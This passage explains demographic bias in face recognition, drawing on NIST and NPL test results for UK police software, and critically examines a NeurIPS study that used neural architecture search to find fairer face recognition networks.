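Official tests separate two kinds of error that a single accuracy figure combines. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between two different people. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false negatives depend strongly on image quality, and poor lighting of dark skin can raise them. False positive rates differ between groups even with excellent photographs, because some algorithms give pairs of strangers from one group higher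 similarity scores than pairs from another. A single threshold then produces more false matches in the first group. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that demographic differences persist in NIST's latest one-to-one tests.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has published the most detailed recent figures on face recognition software used by police. UK police forces run about 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec algorithm used for these searches with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images, balanced by gender and ethnicity.

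When the person was in the database and NPL set no threshold, the right image came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. A test like InterRace's, in which the right person is always among the candidates, would have shown almost no bias. Demographic differences appeared when the person was not in the database and the software should have returned nobody. At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned at least one wrong candidate in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The rate was 0.4 percent for Black men and 9.9 percent for Black women. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent, but even the low end is far above the rate for white people.

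At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives but found fewer of the people who were in the database: 97.9 percent of Asian, 91.3 percent of white and 86.9 percent of Black people. The Home Office says the success rate is over 99 percent at the setting police use. In NPL's test, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower.

A false positive puts the person in the database at risk, because they become a possible suspect. Who that person is depends on both the algorithm and whom the police search for. NPL calculated that, at a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 37 percent of the top-ranked wrong candidates if police searched equally for all six combinations of gender and ethnicity. If searches followed arrest numbers, Black women's share would fall to 9 percent and white men's would rise from 4 to 29 percent.

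The main safeguard is human review, in which a trained operator and then an investigator must compare the faces and look for other evidence. The Maryland results give some reason for caution, since untrained participants were least accurate on darker-skinned women, and the software selects candidates who look like the person sought. Trained operators may do better. But a police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to mistaken face matches as of March 2026.

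Police choices also affected the British results. Liberty Investigates reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Biometric Update reported in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that the software was out of date and that Cognitec's later versions had improved in NIST's demographic tests. The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

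Some newer tests are encouraging. Essex Police (2026) paused its live face recognition after receiving a Cambridge study of the system. The National Physical Laboratory then found no statistically significant bias at three threshold settings, and well under one false alert per 1,000 faces. At that rate, few people in any group would trigger a false alert, but having so few errors also makes a difference between groups harder to detect.

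## Searching for fairer network designs

The corrections that Cherepanova's team tried in 2021 changed how a network learned but not its architecture, the arrangement of its layers and operations. Dooley, Sukthanker and four colleagues, including Dickerson, changed the architecture itself in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2023), which they presented at NeurIPS. They first compared existing architectures to see whether some were fairer than others, and then used software to search for new ones.

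### A survey of 29 architectures

The team took 29 architectures from timm, a public library of image-recognition networks, and trained each one separately with the CosFace, ArcFace and MagFace heads. They also varied the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights during training, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. This gave 9 to 13 versions of each architecture and a total of 355 training runs. The photographs came from gender-balanced subsets of CelebA, which has more than 200,000 images of 10,177 people, and VGGFace2, which has 3.1 million images of 9,131 people. The group had already documented faulty labels in CelebA.

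For each test photograph, the researchers checked whose photograph had the closest embedding. The error is the share of cases in which it was someone else's. To measure fairness, they used each photograph's rank, the number of other people's photographs that lie closer to it than the right match does. A correct identification has rank 0. The main fairness score is the rank disparity:

rank disparity = | average rank of men's photographs − average rank of women's photographs |

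Suppose a test has four photographs of women, with ranks 0, 0, 0 and 8, and four of men, with ranks 0, 0, 2 and 2. The average ranks are 2 for women and 1 for men, so the rank disparity is 1. The average is worse for women, even though the software misidentified one photograph of a woman and two of men, because a single very bad result can dominate an average. If every photograph had rank 50, the disparity would be zero, but the software would never identify anyone. A low disparity is therefore useful only if the error is also low.

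Among networks with an error below 30 percent, Dooley and colleagues found a correlation between error and rank disparity of only 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2, so choosing the most accurate network does not reliably give the fairest one. On VGGFace2, however, networks with very low error also had low disparity. The number of weights in a network did not predict its fairness either.

When networks are judged on two measures, there may be no single best one. A network is Pareto-optimal if no other network is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Versions of five architecture families were Pareto-optimal on CelebA, and versions of two were Pareto-optimal on VGGFace2. Dual Path Networks (DPN) were among them on both datasets and had the lowest error on each, so the team built its search around them.

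Some of the differences in the survey may be due to chance. When the team later retrained the strongest networks from three random starting points, the results varied widely for some of them, including VoVNet, which had been Pareto-optimal on CelebA.

### How the search worked

A DPN repeats one block of three convolutions many times. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across its input and combines the values under the grid. The standard block uses 1×1, 3×3 and 1×1 grids. The search could give each of the three operations a 1×1, 3×3 or 5×5 grid, and could place batch normalization, a step that rescales the values, before or after the convolution or leave it out. That makes nine choices for each operation and 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible blocks, though Dooley and colleagues give the number as 243, apparently by mistake. A three-digit code records the choices. For example, SMAC_301 is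 a network found by the search program SMAC whose block uses operations 3, 0 and 1.

The program chose the head, the optimizer and the learning rate at the same time, because a setting that suits one architecture may not suit another. In the survey, for example, Xception65 had done best with the ArcFace head, and Inception-ResNet with MagFace or CosFace.

Training every combination in full would have taken too much computing time. SMAC fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose which combination to try next. It gave candidates a short training run of 25 passes through the data and reserved longer runs, up to 100 passes, for the more promising ones. It combined error and rank disparity into one score and varied their relative weight to explore different trade-offs. Even so, the project used 88,493 hours of computing on graphics cards, or about ten years on a single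 card.

The team ran one search on each collection, finding three candidates with CelebA and one with VGGFace2. They then retrained each candidate from three random starting points and tested it on photographs not used in the search.

They describe this as the first neural architecture search for fairness and state that no earlier work had used such a search to design fair models for any application, but Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2022) had already used one, in *The Larger The Fairer?*, for software that diagnoses skin diseases from photographs. Their program, FaHaNa, rewarded each candidate network for accuracy, penalized it for performing differently on lighter and darker skin, and rejected it if it was too slow for a small device. The best network it found had an unfairness score of 0.197, compared with 0.452 for one widely used small network, and was also more accurate. This earlier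 work is consistent with the narrower claim to be the first to search for fair face recognition models.

### The searched networks against the standard ones

The table shows the main results with and without label flipping, one of the corrections that Cherepanova's team had tried. Error is in percent, and lower is better in every column.

| Network | Trained on | Error | Rank disparity | Error with flipping | Rank disparity with flipping |
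|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC_301 (searched) | VGGFace2 | 3.66 | 0.23 | 4.95 | 0.18 |
| DPN | VGGFace2 | 3.56 | 0.27 | 5.87 | 0.32 |
| ReXNet | VGGFace2 | 4.09 | 0.27 | 5.73 | 0.45 |
| Swin | VGGFace2 | 5.47 | 0.38 | 5.75 | 0.44 |
| SMAC_000 (searched) | CelebA | 3.25 | 2.18 | 5.20 | 0.03 |
| SMAC_010 (searched) | CelebA | 4.14 | 2.27 | 12.27 | 5.46 |
| SMAC_680 (searched) | CelebA | 3.22 | 1.96 | 12.42 | 4.50 |
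| ArcFace baseline | CelebA | 11.30 | 4.60 | 13.56 | 2.70 |

Dooley and colleagues write in their abstract that their networks dominate all other high-performance architectures on both collections, "often by large margins". This holds on CelebA, where the searched networks had lower error and lower disparity than every standard network with an error below 10 percent. One version of DPN was also Pareto-optimal on CelebA, but its error was 13 percent.

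According to the figures in the table, the claim does not hold on VGGFace2. The searched network was slightly fairer than the standard DPN but slightly less accurate, so neither was better on both measures. However, the appendix lists the DPN's error as 3.56 percent in one comparison and 3.98 percent in four others, and at 3.98 percent the searched network would be better on both. The authors do not explain the discrepancy, and the margin is small either way.

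Most of the gender gap also remained. The accuracy and error ratio that Dooley and colleagues report imply that SMAC_301 failed on about 5.2 percent of women's photographs and 2.2 percent of men's. The appendix figures for the standard DPN imply about 5.9 and 2.1 percent. The search therefore narrowed the gap by less than a percentage point, and SMAC_301 still made more than twice as many errors on women as on men.

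The most striking figure in the paper is a 98.9 percent cut in rank disparity, from 2.63 to 0.03. It comes from adding label flipping to SMAC_000, not from the search alone, and the network's error rose from 3.25 to 5.20 percent. The 2.63 is supposed to be the lowest disparity among the networks in an earlier comparison, but the table shows three searched networks below it. Measured against SMAC_000's own disparity of 2.18, the cut is 98.6 percent.

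An engineer could not rely on this result, however. Flipping more than doubled the disparity of the other two CelebA networks and roughly tripled or quadrupled their error. It raised the error of all eight networks in the table and reduced the disparity of only three. In the network with the near-zero figure, flipping may have happened to shift the two groups' average ranks to almost the same value.

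Even without any correction, the best network found by the search had lower error and lower disparity on each dataset than the standard networks in the table did with label flipping, larger margins or gender information removed. On CelebA, though, the only standard network in that comparison was the ArcFace baseline.

The strength of that baseline is unclear. The paper gives ArcFace's error on CelebA as 4.35 percent in the text and 11.30 percent in the table, without explanation. It also gives the search's best error as 3.10 percent in the text and 3.22 percent in the table. The search cut the error by 29 percent according to the figures in the text, or by 72 percent according to those in the table.

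On VGGFace2, changing the margins reduced the Swin network's disparity from 0.38 to 0.25, nearly as low as the searched network's 0.23, and slightly reduced its error. These results do not support the team's claim, in an AutoML.org post summarizing *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, that architecture and settings are "much more important and impactful than the mitigation strategy itself".

### Other datasets, race and age

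Dooley and colleagues tested the searched networks, without further training, on six standard face recognition datasets, and they were more accurate than the standard networks on all six. On one that pairs photographs taken from different angles, SMAC_301 scored 81.4 percent, compared with 73.0 percent for the best standard network trained on VGGFace2. This is the strongest evidence for the search, because the gains are large and the search had never used these images.

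The team had searched for networks that were fair between men and women, and then checked whether those networks were also fairer by race and age. For race, they made ten comparisons, using five fairness measures on networks trained on each of the two collections. The searched networks dominated in five and were Pareto-optimal in the other five. The authors write that their networks always outperform the existing ones, but a Pareto-optimal network may only offer a different trade-off.

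For age, the researchers divided people into four groups and compared the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. The gap was 18.8 points for SMAC_301 and between 21.1 and 28.9 points for the standard networks trained on the same data. The searched network is fairer, but its gap is still very large.

To find out why the searched network, SMAC_301, was fairer, the researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to guess a person's gender from the values in a network's last layer. The probe was right 70 percent of the time for SMAC_301 and 86 to 91 percent of the time for three versions of the DPN. Using the layer before that, it was right 68 percent of the time for SMAC_301 and 94 to 95 percent for the DPNs. Gender is evidently harder to recover from SMAC_301, and the researchers take this as a sign that the network relies less on gender to identify people.

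That does not establish why its results are fairer. In the 2021 experiments, removing gender information from embeddings sometimes widened the accuracy gap between men and women, so a network's embeddings can contain little information about gender while its accuracy still differs between the two groups.

The winning blocks also do not point to a simple design rule. The authors observe that the search favored 3×3 convolutions with batch normalization, but by their own numbering, none of the three CelebA networks contains a 3×3 convolution, and SMAC_301 contains only one.

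### Whether bias is inherent to an architecture

Dooley and colleagues conclude that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". Their experiments support the weaker claim that the choice of architecture and training settings affects the size of the gap.

The experiments do not separate the effects of architecture from those of training settings. Two versions of the same DPN, trained on VGGFace2 with different optimizers, scored 93.0 and 78.7 percent on LFW, one of the six other datasets, so architecture does not explain that 14-point difference. The search could also choose any learning rate within a wide range, whereas the standard networks got only their default rate and one or two fixed alternatives. The published comparisons don't include a standard DPN tuned as thoroughly, so some of the searched networks' advantage may come from better settings rather than better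 architecture.

The paper also argues that untrained networks are biased in the same ways and to the same extent as trained ones, which would mean that the bias is already in the architecture. It cites *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (2022), by Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues, including Dooley and Goldblum. That study tested networks with random weights on CelebA, and they did identify men more accurately than women, even when the test set had equal numbers of each.

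Cherepanova and colleagues more cautiously inferred from this that bias had some source other than the imbalances they had studied. They called for further work and did not attribute the bias to the architecture. The source could instead be the photographs. A network with random weights can still match two pictures that look much alike, so it would do better on men if pictures of the same man tend to be more alike than pictures of the same woman. CelebA's near-duplicates and pairs from the same event could have that effect if they are more common for men, though nobody has shown that they are.

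The same study has evidence against reading "inherent" as unavoidable, though an architecture may still make a gap more likely. The researchers trained six models, three architectures with two heads each, on sets of 3,967 people, varying the share of men from none to all. Equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal accuracy, but the gap closed for all six models when the sets had about 10 percent men and 90 percent women. MobileFaceNet had a smaller gap in percentage points than the other two architectures, but the ratio of women's errors to men's was similar for all the models.

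Sheng and colleagues found that network architecture mattered more in skin-disease diagnosis. One small network trained with five times as many images of darker skin was still less fair than a larger network trained without the extra images. They also found that larger networks were generally fairer, which the Maryland survey did not find for faces.

### Later studies of architecture

Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025) reported the most systematic recent test in *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*. They combined ten models, four loss functions and seven test datasets into 266 configurations. The models predicted gender rather than matching faces to people, so the study is only indirect evidence about face recognition.

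Some of Jaiswal and colleagues' comparisons isolate the architecture better than the Maryland survey did. When they added residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past a layer, to a small network, its accuracy rose for women and fell for men. But the test data mattered at least as much. The same model could favor men on one gender-balanced collection of well-known people and women on another of the three tested, which suggests that bias is not a fixed property of an architecture. They conclude that architecture, loss function and data all affect the gap, separately and in combination.

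Two studies of related tasks also find that architecture only partly explains bias. *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) examines software that detects attempts to fool a face recognition system, such as with a printed photograph. A transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another, had a gap of 0.13 percent between African and East Asian people, compared with 0.75 percent for an earlier method. But that transformer had already been trained on a large general collection of images. A smaller one trained from scratch had an error rate 3.3 times as high for one ethnic group as for another. Because the two transformers also differ in size, the comparison cannot show how much the earlier training contributed. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), which examines software that reads facial expressions, likewise concludes that better architectures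 alone cannot eliminate bias.

Later methods search over more than the network's architecture. The program in *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024) also chooses how many examples from each group go into each training batch, and it trains each candidate with a loss function that takes fairness into account.

### From benchmark to use

These tests, like the InterRace questions, always include the right person, so a low rank disparity does not rule out unequal false matches like those NPL found in the British police software.

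The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 now specifies how to measure and report fairness in face recognition systems. But according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), most studies still report accuracy with a separate threshold for each group, instead of comparing groups at the single threshold that a working system would use.

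Dooley and colleagues wanted their networks tested thoroughly across different populations before being used. They also acknowledged that CelebA, VGGFace2 and the other datasets consist of images taken from the web without the subjects' informed consent. They had considered Casual Conversations, whose subjects did consent, but could not use it because of its license.

They also warned that companies or governments could cite a less biased system to justify deploying more face recognition, which could cause other harms. They wrote that whether engineers can reduce a system's bias is a different question from whether anyone should use the system. They were more optimistic about applying the search to less contested technologies, where specialists and policy experts could choose the fairness measure that suits the problem.
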